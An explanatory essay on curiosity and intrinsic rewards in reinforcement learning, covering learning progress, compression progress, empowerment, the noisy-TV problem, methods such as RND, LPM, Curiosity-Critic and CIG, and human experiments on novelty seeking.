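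Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested the idea in the Playground Experiment, which they published in 2007. They put a four-legged robot on a baby's play mat with a toy elephant it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit. A second robot imitated its sounds whenever it looked at that robot while making them. The first robot could turn its head, open its mouth, swing a leg and vocalize, but it had no information about what these movements would do. It learned in a loop:

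1. The robot chose a movement and predicted what it would sense afterwards.
2. It compared the prediction with the result and updated its model.
3. A separate module tracked how fast errors were falling for that kind of movement in that kind of situation.
4. The robot usually chose its next movement from the group with the fastest recent progress, but sometimes tried another.

The robot also had to form the groups itself, by gradually dividing its possible movements and situations into regions that differed in how easily it could learn them.

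In every run the robot moved through stages. It typically began with random movements, then tried various actions on the objects, and later settled on actions that suited particular objects. The order varied between runs, with some stages reversed, although the starting settings were the same. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this variation with the differences between individual children.

Nobody programmed the stages, so the experiment is good evidence that a reward for progress can produce them. It is weaker evidence about infants, because the designers chose a few suitable toys and supplied the basic movements. The robot also looked only for short-term progress, and everything returned to its starting position after each trial.

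A later model applied the same reward to speech. A learner with a simulated vocal tract could experiment with its own sounds or imitate those of a simulated caregiver. At first it rarely imitated, because the caregiver's sounds were too difficult for it to make any progress. It learned to produce a voice, then to vary it, then to form simple syllables, and it imitated more as it improved. Human infants go through a similar sequence.

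Learning progress could also explain why people and animals often prefer moderate novelty. An agent that follows its own progress will tend to choose activities of medium difficulty without having to measure difficulty or decide what counts as medium. By contrast, Rolls's claim that animals like what is "somewhat" novel does not explain how an animal could tell how much novelty is enough.

### Compression progress

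Schmidhuber generalized the idea from prediction to compression. A program that has found a pattern in its data can store the data in fewer bits, as when a law of gravity replaces a long list of falling apples. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that an agent should keep its whole history, look for shorter ways to encode it, and receive a reward for the bits it saves:

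reward = (bits needed before learning) − (bits needed after learning)

Recording ten presses of the switch takes 10 bits at even odds. After those presses, the counting agent gives the light a probability of 11/12, and the same record takes only 1.3 bits. This saves 8.7 bits, ignoring the space needed to store the predictor. Ten evenly split coin tosses take 10 bits both before and after the agent learns from them, and 100 looks at the TV take about 564 bits both times.

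The theory implies that a dark room and a screen of static are equally boring, because the agent can already compress the darkness almost completely and can never compress the static. What counts as noise also depends on the agent. The digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often each digit occurs, but a short program can generate them all.

Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while the observer is still finding shorter descriptions. The best song to play next is therefore one with patterns the listener can still learn, rather than one just heard ten times or one so strange that it sounds like noise. *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2010) defines "fun" as the learning progress of the agent's predictor. Schmidhuber extends the theory to science, art and jokes, but supports these extensions mostly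 with examples, such as his own grin while learning to juggle. He suggests experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest.

Compression progress takes a lot of computation to measure, because the agent has to encode its whole history again each time it learns. It can also reward the agent for finding a pattern that isn't there. If six of the ten coin tosses are heads, the counting agent raises its probability of heads to 7/12 and can then record the tosses in 9.7 bits. The agent is rewarded for saving 0.3 bits, even though its predictions for future tosses have become slightly worse.

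### How an agent can earn progress without improving

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, show how to prevent such false progress. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people or programs aim at it directly.) They test the agent's model on a fixed set of examples that the agent can neither choose nor inspect. If E is the model's error on this set, the reward at step t is:

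r_t = E_(t−1) − E_t

These rewards add up to the first error minus the last, because the intermediate errors cancel. Suppose the error falls from 1.0 to 0.4, rises to 0.9 as the agent forgets, and falls to 0.4 again. The rewards are 0.6, −0.5 and 0.5, which add up to the real improvement of 0.6. If the designer counted negative progress as zero, the total would be 1.1, and the agent could earn another 0.5 each time it forgot and relearned the same thing.

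The same argument limits the reward an agent can earn from noise. Its average error on a fair coin can't stay below 1 bit, so it can earn at most its starting error minus 1 bit. This limit is 0.74 bits for the agent that expected heads 90% of the time and zero for one that started at even odds. Mittal and Gupta proved these results and checked the core of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

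Their experiments show how much the conditions matter. Measured progress was about 40 times larger on the data the agent had just chosen to study than on the sealed set. A model trained directly on a small test set appeared to improve by 2.39 but did 1.50 worse on fresh examples. An agent can also exploit information leaked through repeated feedback from the same set.

The sealed set suits a program with a designer better than it suits an animal, because someone has to choose the examples in it, and that choice determines what counts as progress. A child or a robot exploring alone can measure progress only with its own experience, so it can't get the same guarantee.

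### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of how good a situation is that would apply to any animal or machine. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium, status gives a chimpanzee and money gives a person more options. Empowerment measures these options by how much an agent's actions can determine what it senses later:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action or series of actions, S is what it senses afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result:

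I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the average surprise at the result when the action is unknown, and H(S | A) is the average surprise that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it does.

Now suppose the agent has two buttons for each device. If one button turns the light on and the other turns it off, the two results are equally likely when the agent presses the buttons equally often. The button pressed fully determines whether the light is on, so the switch gives 1 bit of empowerment. If both buttons toss the coin, knowing which one the agent pressed doesn't help predict the result, so the empowerment is 0 bits.

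Suppose the TV's buttons are "hold", which keeps the current picture, and "change", which picks one of the 50 at random. If the agent presses each half the time, the picture changes 49% of the time, because "change" brings back the same picture once in 50 tries. Uncertainty about whether the picture will change is almost exactly 1 bit. Once the button is known, none of it remains for "hold" and 0.14 bits remain for "change", an average of 0.07. The result is 1 − 0.07, or about 0.93 bits, and the best possible mix of buttons barely improves on it. (Which new picture appears doesn't matter, since the agent has no influence over that.)

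The TV with buttons is therefore almost as empowering as the light switch, although most of what it shows is random. Starting and stopping the noise counts as control. An agent seeking empowerment could stay with this TV if nothing nearby offered more, but it would prefer a panel with four buttons that each had a different, predictable effect, because that panel provides 2 bits of empowerment.

Noise that the agent can't control usually reduces empowerment. The TV without buttons gives no empowerment, and a two-way switch that does the opposite of what the agent wants one time in ten gives only 0.53 bits. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent also had less empowerment near another agent whose behaviour it could not accurately predict. As a result, agents that sought empowerment avoided collisions without being given a rule to do so.

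Empowerment also depends on the senses, so an agent that can't see the light gets no empowerment from the switch, however reliable the wiring. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that evolution may favour bodies whose senses can detect the effects of their actions, and that a sense of control may guide an animal when fatal mistakes are too rare for its species to adapt much to them. This would supply the adaptive reason missing from Rolls's entry on control. However, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, describe such ideas as hypotheses that nobody has conclusively tested.

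### Calculating control several steps ahead

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. For example, if an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay still, it can reach 61 squares in five steps on an open floor, which gives 5.9 bits. At the end of a long corridor it can reach only six, which gives 2.6 bits. An agent seeking empowerment would therefore leave the corridor for the open floor.

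The agent has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions to check, and nearly 10 million sequences of ten. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses a sample of them to reduce the computation. When the results of actions are uncertain, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action until the mutual information stops rising. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too slow for a robot to use while operating, and proposes a faster approximation.

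The answer also depends on which observations count. The original formula usually counts only what the agent senses at the end of a fixed number of steps. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) counts everything the agent senses along the way and lets each action depend on what has happened so far. Over ten steps, the original version still gives about 0.93 bits for the TV with buttons and 1 bit for the light switch, while the newer version gives about 9.3 and 10 bits.

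### Having options without using them

A traveller at an airport with eight flights to choose from has 3 bits of empowerment over where to go next. Boarding a plane removes that choice, so an agent that sought only empowerment might stay in the departure hall. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximizes empowerment won't seek out the state a designer wants if that state isn't highly empowered. Empowerment is useful for avoiding dead ends and staying prepared when the task is still unknown, but an agent needs some other goal to make use of its options.

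Empowerment is also a poor guide to unfamiliar places. An agent that has never tried the two buttons of the light switch may give each an even chance of turning on the light. As far as it can tell, the buttons make no difference, so it calculates an empowerment of 0 bits, the same as for the coin. In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, agents that estimated empowerment from what they had learned so far mostly stayed in familiar areas. Agents given an accurate model of the whole world spent most of their time in a room with many exits.

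## Why does a reward for surprise draw agents to noise?

A reward for surprise draws agents to noise because learning removes only part of the surprise. In the example, surprise at the switch soon disappeared, but surprise at the TV with 50 pictures stayed at 5.6 bits however often the agent looked. A short calculation shows that some surprise remains wherever outcomes are random.

### The surprise that remains after learning

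Suppose outcome i of some event really happens with probability pᵢ, and the agent's model gives it probability qᵢ. The surprise when it happens is −log₂ qᵢ, so the average surprise is:

−Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the event, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which measures how random it is. KL is the same divergence as in the formula for information gain, but here it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. As the agent learns, q approaches p and the KL term falls to zero. The entropy stays the same because it doesn't depend on the model. Burda and colleagues pointed out in their study of curiosity in 54 environments that an agent with a perfect model still expects a reward equal to the entropy, and will seek out whatever has the most entropy.

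The agent that expected a fair coin to land heads 90% of the time has 1.74 bits of surprise, of which 0.74 come from its mistaken belief and 1 comes from the coin's randomness. The designer wanted to reward the agent for the 0.74 bits it could eliminate by learning, but the reward also includes the 1 bit it can't.

Entropy is highest when there are many equally likely outcomes, so a TV that shows 100 pictures at random gives one more bit of surprise per look than a TV that shows 50. Suppose each unexplored room in a maze gives 3 bits of surprise, but only on the first visit. The TV with 50 pictures gives 5.6 bits every time, so an agent rewarded only for surprise would get the most reward by never leaving it. If each new room gave 8 bits, the agent would get more reward by visiting the rooms first, but after the last one it would return to the TV for good.

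Many agents measure surprise as squared error instead of bits, and the error that remains after learning is the variance. If a pixel is 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. A picture made of 200 such pixels leaves a squared error of 50, however long the agent studies it.

Outcomes can have the same effect without being truly random. A door that opens every 37 steps looks random to an agent that can't keep time. In their work on random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, random outcomes, a model that lacks capacity or information, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. Only the first cause means that the agent needs more experience of a place, but a reward for prediction error doesn't distinguish it from the others.

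### A television in a maze

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment, and Burda and colleagues built one in 2018. They used a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned one point for reaching it. Agents trained on that point alone never reached the goal. Agents that also received a reward for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time.

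The researchers then added a TV to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, whether the agent predicted random features of the scene or the inverse-model features that Pathak and colleagues had designed to filter out irrelevant detail. The inverse model is trained to infer the agent's action, and a new picture on the TV is evidence that the agent changed the channel. Training therefore favors features that encode the TV, even though the next picture is unpredictable.

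Although the TV distracted agents, some did eventually learn to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran for long enough. The study doesn't explain how. One likely reason is that agents act partly at random during training, so a few reach the goal by chance, and from then on the point for reaching it competes with the intrinsic reward from the TV. By the entropy argument, surprise at the TV never runs out, but an agent with a task may still earn more reward by leaving. That depends on β, the weight of the intrinsic reward, and on how much of the goal's value the agent has discovered.

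### Unreliable controls

Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed the problem in that study's video games, but they soon found it in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorizing a fixed series of moves, researchers often make the game's controls "sticky", so the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In the RND experiments, the comparison agent earned its intrinsic reward from a forward model's errors. By the end of training, it was going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, the sticky controls made it impossible to predict whether one more step would take the agent across, so the prediction error there stayed high.

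Squared error may explain why the agent chose a boundary between rooms. Suppose a step across the boundary has a one-in-four chance of failing, and the features of the two rooms are 10 units apart. Even the best possible prediction then has an average squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 × 10², or 18.75. In the middle of a room, the features after a successful step and a failed one might differ by only 1 unit, which gives an error of 0.19. The outcome is equally uncertain in both places, but the error is larger at the boundary because crossing into another room changes the whole screen.

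This agent scored far below the one with no bonus. The designer wanted it to find rooms it hadn't learned about, but it found the place where its own controls were hardest to predict. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!. The problem can therefore occur without a TV or anything else that looks like noise to a person watching. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip in a doorway could have the same problem.

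### Why RND is only a partial cure

RND avoids this particular trap because it predicts a fixed target network's response to each observation, rather than what comes next. An agent crossing between two familiar rooms earns little reward, since the predictor has already learned the target network's responses to both. A TV with 50 pictures would stop attracting the agent for the same reason.

A TV that keeps showing new pictures can keep the predictor's error high, even though the target is deterministic, because the predictor has never trained on the current picture. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this in a grid of 900 squares. Each square in the left half had its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each square in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the agent would practically never see the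 same random pattern twice.

The agent started on the noisy side, next to the boundary, and its world model tried to predict the pattern on the square it occupied. Bhaskara and Wang then measured the model's error on the learnable left half. When RND received the pixel patterns, the agent spent only 1.3% of its last 5,000 steps on that side, and the model's final error was 6.84. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √50, or about 7.07, so this agent had learned almost nothing. When RND received the agent's position instead, so that familiarity didn't depend on the pattern shown, the error fell to 2.22.

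This fix is easy in a grid, where the designer knows which part of the input is noise. A robot with a camera has no separate input for the noise-free part of the world. Even with positions as input, the agent spent nearly half of its last 5,000 steps on the noisy side, because the bonus rewards visits to unfamiliar squares whether or not the agent can learn anything from them.

Noise can also keep distracting an agent after it has found its goal. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a number to the observations of agents in a four-room maze. The number was always zero in three of the rooms, but in the fourth it took a random value between 0 and 11 at every step. Even after discovering the goal, an agent with an RND bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent trained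 by a goal-directed method.

The goal-directed method has no novelty bonus. It gives every state an internal representation and chooses actions that lead toward states whose representations resemble the goal's. Places the agent has searched without success gradually lose that resemblance, so the agent moves on. The comparison is a little unfair to RND, because the goal-directed agent knows from the start what the goal state is. The noise lowered success rates less than the time spent in the noisy room suggests. The RND agent's rate fell by about 11% from 90%, and the goal-directed agent's by about 8% from 98%.

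The effect of noise depends on the task. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, gave agents an action that randomly recoloured part of the scene. With this distraction, RND's successes dropped to nearly zero in three grid-world tasks, but it kept most of its coverage in a puzzle where a robot arm presses buttons. RND may have kept its coverage because the agent had to press a real puzzle button to change the colours, so seeking out the noise also made it interact with the puzzle.

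### Rewarding improvement

A reward for improvement should ignore noise, since noise never becomes more predictable, but improvement is hard to measure. A simple method is to check the model's error on an observation, train the model on that observation, check the error again and reward the difference. But when a network trains on a random picture, its prediction moves toward that picture and its error on it falls. The agent is rewarded for this drop, even though the training doesn't help it predict the next random picture. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an agent using this one-step method finished with an error of 2.94, worse than the 2.35 of an agent that moved at random.

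Learning progress monitoring (LPM), the 2025 method of Hou and colleagues, avoids this by testing the current model on an observation before training on it. It compares the model's error with a second network's estimate of the previous model's error. Both errors are on a logarithmic scale, so the reward depends on proportional improvement. Cutting an error from 8 to 4 gives the same reward as cutting one from 0.2 to 0.1.

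Hou and colleagues first tested LPM's reward on pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 training steps. AMA, an earlier method that estimates the noise in each outcome and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and gave the two kinds of outcome different rewards until then. EDT, which rewards states that are far in time from those already visited, gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout.

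They then let agents explore a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall showed random pixels, and in another, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most places in both, averaging 1,434 in the first and 1,340 in the second. EDT led in the maze without noise, with 1,276. LPM's average over all three versions was about 1,348, which implies about 1,269 in the noise-free maze. A noisy wall shouldn't make LPM explore better, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

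A third test used MountainCar, a simple task in which a car moves along a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Method | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
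|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least when noise was present, but it explored less than several rivals when there was none. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is small, each figure averages only five runs, and LPM's runs varied widely. Some loss was unavoidable because the car stood still whenever an agent used the noisy control.

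In the Atari tests, idle actions produced random photographs. LPM had the best results in four of six games. This noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed more than 40 million.

Hou and colleagues' proof that the reward tracks information gain assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, has the same spread everywhere and is independent from one step to the next. Random photographs don't meet these assumptions, so the evidence that LPM works with them comes mainly from experiments. LPM also depends on the model improving quickly enough for the second network to detect the improvement. If an agent can master a subject only slowly, the reward may be too small to keep the agent working on it.

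### Subtracting what cannot be learned

Bhaskara and Wang's own method, Curiosity-Critic, rewards the agent for improvement that is still possible. They start from a natural aim, which is to reduce the model's error on everything the agent has visited. Over a whole training run, the contribution of each visit is the error at the time of the visit minus the error that the fully trained model would make there. The agent can't know the second number in advance, so a small network called the critic estimates it:

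1. The world model predicts the pattern on the current square, and the agent measures the error.
2. The model trains on the pattern it has just observed.
3. The agent measures the remaining error, and the critic trains to predict this number from the agent's position.
4. The reward is the first error minus the critic's estimate, with negative results counted as zero.

If the error on a noisy square is 7.1 and the estimate of how much error comes from chance is 7.07, the reward is the difference, 0.03. On a learnable square with an error of 5 and an estimate of 0.5, the reward is 4.5. An ordinary prediction-error reward is the special case in which the estimate is always zero, which assumes that none of the error comes from chance.

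The critic can learn faster than the model because it only has to estimate how hard a square is to predict, not what the square will show. Its estimate for noisy squares came within 5% of the true value after about 400 of the 35,000 steps. The table compares the methods' results, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Time on the learnable half late in training |
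|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | About 0% |
| RND on pixel patterns | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Curiosity-Critic had the lowest error of any method that didn't know the noise level beforehand. Random movement did well partly because the grid had no walls and the agent started beside the learnable half, so it would probably do much worse in a maze. The visit-count agent's result is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang attribute its error to the time it spent on noisy squares, but late in training it spent less time there than the random agent and still had more than twice the error.

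The method assumes that the critic can predict from the agent's situation how much error will remain. If the critic's estimate is too low for a noisy square, the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning, which corrects the estimate. An estimate that is too high for a learnable square is harder to correct, because the reward is zero and the agent has no incentive to go back. In the experiment, three moves in ten were random, which gave the critic some chance to correct such overestimates. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in this grid, where 200 pixels and a position describe everything.

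The critic's estimate also depends on the agent's model. A small network may never learn a complicated but regular pattern, and the critic would then treat the pattern as noise. This saves that agent time, but a low reward can then result from the limits of the learner as well as from the randomness of the world.

### Asking several models

Another way to detect noise is to train several models on the same experience and see where they disagree. Suppose five models predict a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. After enough tosses, they all predict about 0.5. Each is still off by about 0.5 on every toss, but they agree, so an agent rewarded for disagreement gets little reward for watching the coin. In a place the agent has barely visited, the models have had little data to learn from, so their predictions differ.

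Conditional information gain (CIG), the 2026 method of Joseph and colleagues, adds a correction for repetition. The agent plans by imagining 15 steps ahead, and a plan that visits the same uncertain corner five times shouldn't earn five times the reward. In simplified form, the reward for each imagined step is:

r = log(D + N − R)

D is the disagreement among five models, N is an estimate of the noise, and R is the part of the disagreement already covered by earlier steps in the plan. Suppose D is 4 and N is 1 at each of two steps. The reward for the first step is log 5, or 1.61. If the second step is unrelated to the first, R is 0 and the reward is again 1.61. If both steps address exactly the same question, R is 4²/(4 + 1), or 3.2, and the reward for the second step falls to log 1.8, or 0.59.

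Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other rewards on twelve tasks, five of which contained noise that the agent could trigger. In the three noisy grid worlds, only CIG and Plan2Explore kept succeeding at more than a negligible rate, and CIG did better than Plan2Explore in all three. Plan2Explore is an older method that rewards disagreement without CIG's correction for repetition. In a maze, a simulated four-legged robot using CIG explored nearly as much when the wall colours changed randomly as when they didn't. Without the correction, the robot learned more slowly in the ordinary maze.

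It didn't perform best in every test. In one grid world without noise, a method that rewards variety in the states visited had about twice as many successes. In the noisy button puzzle, the best result came from multiplying two older bonuses together, and Joseph and colleagues say they don't have a clear explanation.

CIG assumes that five models can represent everything the agent might reasonably believe, and that noise follows a bell curve with the same spread in every situation. It also relies on short plans, because part of the calculation grows with the cube of the plan's length.

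Disagreement methods are immune to this kind of noise only once their models have seen enough of it to settle on the same prediction. That takes time, and a small set of networks may never agree completely, although Joseph and colleagues describe these methods as immune by construction. In Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test, an agent rewarded for disagreement visited a third fewer cells when noise was available. Plan2Explore also explored less in the robot maze when the wall colours changed at random.

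LPM, Curiosity-Critic and CIG can't yet be ranked, because researchers tested them on different tasks. All three come closer than raw surprise to measuring what an agent can learn, but none measures whether it is worth learning. In a second experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues let the agent move freely up and down as well as across the maze, although the start and goal were both on the ground floor. There was no noise, and the extra dimension was perfectly learnable. The RND agent covered about 65% of the enlarged space and the goal-directed agent about 40%, a difference of about 330 cells. A reward for learnable novelty would also give an agent little reason to stay on the ground floor.

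### Skulls, lost trails and dark rooms

Intrinsic rewards can also go wrong when the environment contains no unusual noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues noticed that an RND agent often began to seek out danger once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly.

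Nothing in RND's formula refers to danger, although the agent's repeated jumps over the skull look like thrill-seeking, and Rolls's table of rewards includes "danger, stimulation, excitement". Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous moments are difficult to reach, so they remain rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones. The predictor therefore gets less practice on them, and its error stays higher. The designer used rarity as a sign that the agent had more to discover, but these moments were rare because they were hard to survive, and jumping over the skull again revealed nothing new about the game.

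An agent can also lose track of an area it has only partly explored, a problem that Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues named "detachment" in 2019. Suppose two long corridors lead from the starting room. The agent explores the first third of the left corridor, which uses up the bonus there, and then happens to enter the right one. When it comes back to the start, the nearby part of the left corridor earns nothing, and the unexplored part is too far away to find by accident, so the agent may never return to it. Ecoffet and colleagues' program, Go-Explore, records promising places and goes back to them before exploring further.

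This happens because a novelty bonus disappears as the agent collects it. Burda and colleagues describe these temporary rewards as stepping stones to new states nearby and stress that the policy has to learn to follow them before they vanish. A low bonus correctly shows that the agent has been somewhere before, but it doesn't show whether that place led to somewhere unexplored, which the designer also needed to know.

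An agent rewarded for less surprise would avoid the noisy TV, but it would get the most reward in a dark, silent room where nothing happened. Its predictions there would be perfect and its average surprise would be zero bits, yet it would know almost nothing about the world outside. Accurate predictions are a sign of knowledge only if the agent has faced situations where it could have been wrong.

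This "dark room" problem is a common objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains work to minimize surprise over the long run. Friston replies that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal whose body and brain lead it to expect food, warmth and movement would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising, so it would leave. The reply is reasonable for animals, but it uses expectations to explain much of what other theories explain with rewards, and a program that starts without such expectations has no reason to leave the room.

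## Are people drawn to noise in the same way?

Most people would soon get bored with a screen of static, and researchers often mention this as a difference between people and curious machines. For example, Meng and Cui (2026) write in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* that people are most curious about medium levels of novelty, whereas many artificial agents get more reward as novelty or error increases, so they can fixate on pure randomness.

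The claim that people are drawn to noise in the same way is only partly right. In the most direct test so far, people searching for money kept going back to a set of random pictures, and some did so when they had nothing better to find. But in other experiments, people's curiosity also followed learning progress, moderate surprise or control, and following learning progress can lead people away from noise.

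### Fifty random pictures

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, recruited 63 people through a Swiss university's website. Each participant saw a picture on a screen with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. There were 61 pictures, but the participants didn't know this or how the pictures were connected:

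- Six pictures formed a path to the goals. At each one, one disk led a step forward and another led to a trap.
- Two pictures were traps, and one disk in each led back to the start of the path.
- Fifty pictures made up the random part. A disk at the fourth picture on the path led to one of the fifty at random. From there, two disks led to another random picture and one always led back to the path.
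- Three pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

The random part resembles the TV with 50 pictures and a button for changing the picture. The researchers made the first disk each participant clicked at the fourth picture lead to the random part, to make sure everyone saw it.

Each participant had to find a goal five times and earned its value each time. They knew that there were three goals and what each was worth. The path always led to the same goal, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The researchers randomly assigned the value of this goal for each person. After they excluded six people, 21 had a goal worth 2 francs, 19 had one worth 3 and 17 had one worth 4. After finding their goal once, the 2-franc group could hope to earn up to 8 francs more over the four remaining rounds by reaching the 4-franc goal instead, while the 4-franc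 group knew that no other goal was worth more.

In the first round, people had no sign of whether they were getting closer to a goal, but they still learned to avoid the traps. Between the first and second halves of the round, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share they spent in the random part rose by about the same amount.

From the second round on, people could go straight back to the goal they had found. The less the goal was worth, the longer they took to return to it and the more time they spent in the random part. The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth, though the evidence for this is moderate. The data were 3.7 times as probable if search length stayed the same as if it changed. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random part.

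Getting lost doesn't explain these results well. At the end, the participants drew the connections between a selection of the pictures, and 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goals. For each individual link on that path, at least 75% of the participants drew it.

The 2-franc group's behaviour is weaker evidence of an attraction to noise than the 4-franc group's. As far as the 2-franc group knew, one of the random pictures might have led to a better goal, so they had a good reason to keep looking. The researchers agree that some further search was rational and argue only that the group did too much of it in the random part. The 4-franc group had no such reason to keep looking, and the published figures may understate how much they explored. The researchers excluded four people, three of them from the 4-franc group, for taking more than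 three times their group's average number of clicks. They regarded this as a sign of inattention, but a strong attraction to the random part could also have produced those long searches.

### Which reward fits people's choices?

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four computer models of the participants. Each model with an intrinsic reward learned separate values for money and for that reward, and chose disks using a weighted combination of the two. The weights could change after the first round and could differ between the three groups. The models differed only in their intrinsic reward:

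- Novelty was −log p(s), where p(s) is how often picture s has appeared as a share of all the pictures seen so far.
- Surprise was −log p(s′ | s, a), where p(s′ | s, a) is the estimated chance that disk a at picture s leads to picture s′.
- Information gain was how much the latest click changed the model's estimates of where the disks lead.
- The fourth model had no intrinsic reward. It could still explore, because it could start with high expectations of finding money in places it hadn't tried.

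Suppose someone has seen 200 pictures, including one path picture 20 times and one random picture once. Ignoring a small correction for unseen pictures, novelty is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for the path picture and log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, for the random one. Surprise depends instead on the click that led to the picture. As with the switch and the TV, surprise fades for a disk that always leads to the same place but not for one that can lead to any of 50 places.

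Novelty in this sense never runs out, because it depends on how often a picture is seen relative to the others. If a person saw the 58 non-goal pictures equally often, each would still have a novelty of log₂ 58, or 5.9 bits, but a bonus of 1/√n would fall toward zero for all of them as n grew.

The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested its predictions on the rest. Novelty seeking was by far the most probable model for most people and ranked first in each of the three groups. Information gain came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. It also came closest to reproducing 43 summary statistics of the participants' behaviour, such as the share of time they spent in the random part. To check that the models could be told apart, the researchers generated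 artificial data from each one, and their method always identified the right model.

A good fit doesn't prove that people's brains calculate novelty. Each model with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters, and the one without had 19. Testing the models on new participants guards against overfitting, but many mechanisms could produce similar choices. Modirshanechi and colleagues make the same point and describe their models as tools for summarizing data rather than theories of how people think. They didn't test empowerment, and they had no separate model for learning progress, which they treat as related to information gain.

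The result agrees with an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people to find a goal picture by clicking on disks. There were ten other pictures, each with four disks. Random clicking would have taken about 10,000 clicks to reach the goal, but the participants took 118 on average. Novelty seeking explained their search better than seeking surprise or uncertainty did.

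Surprise seemed to have a different role. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers secretly swapped two pictures, and the participants found the goal again after an average of 68 clicks. In the best model, surprise sped up learning after such a change. Xu and colleagues explain the difference between novelty and surprise with a kitchen whose fridge is away for repair. The kitchen looks novel without the fridge, but it surprises only someone who didn't know the fridge would be gone.

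In the 2021 experiment, however, seeking novelty led people toward the goal, because they kept falling into the traps and so saw the pictures near the goal least often. The 2025 experiment added the random part so that seeking novelty could also lead people away from the goal.

### Static, channels and endless scrolling

Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that their participants could click to change the picture, rather than just passively watch a grey, flickering screen. Burda and colleagues' agents could similarly change the channel on the TV in their maze. The human experiment therefore doesn't show that people enjoy static.

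It also doesn't separate the appeal of new pictures from the appeal of controlling when they change. An experiment could do this by letting some people change the pictures and showing others the same sequence without letting them control it.

People may also find static boring because every frame looks much the same to them. Each frame is new to a computer that compares pixels, but a person probably sees it as familiar static. The 50 pictures were different enough for people to recognize. A third of the participants or slightly fewer correctly linked one particular random picture to the path, and half of those who did had never gone directly from one to the other.

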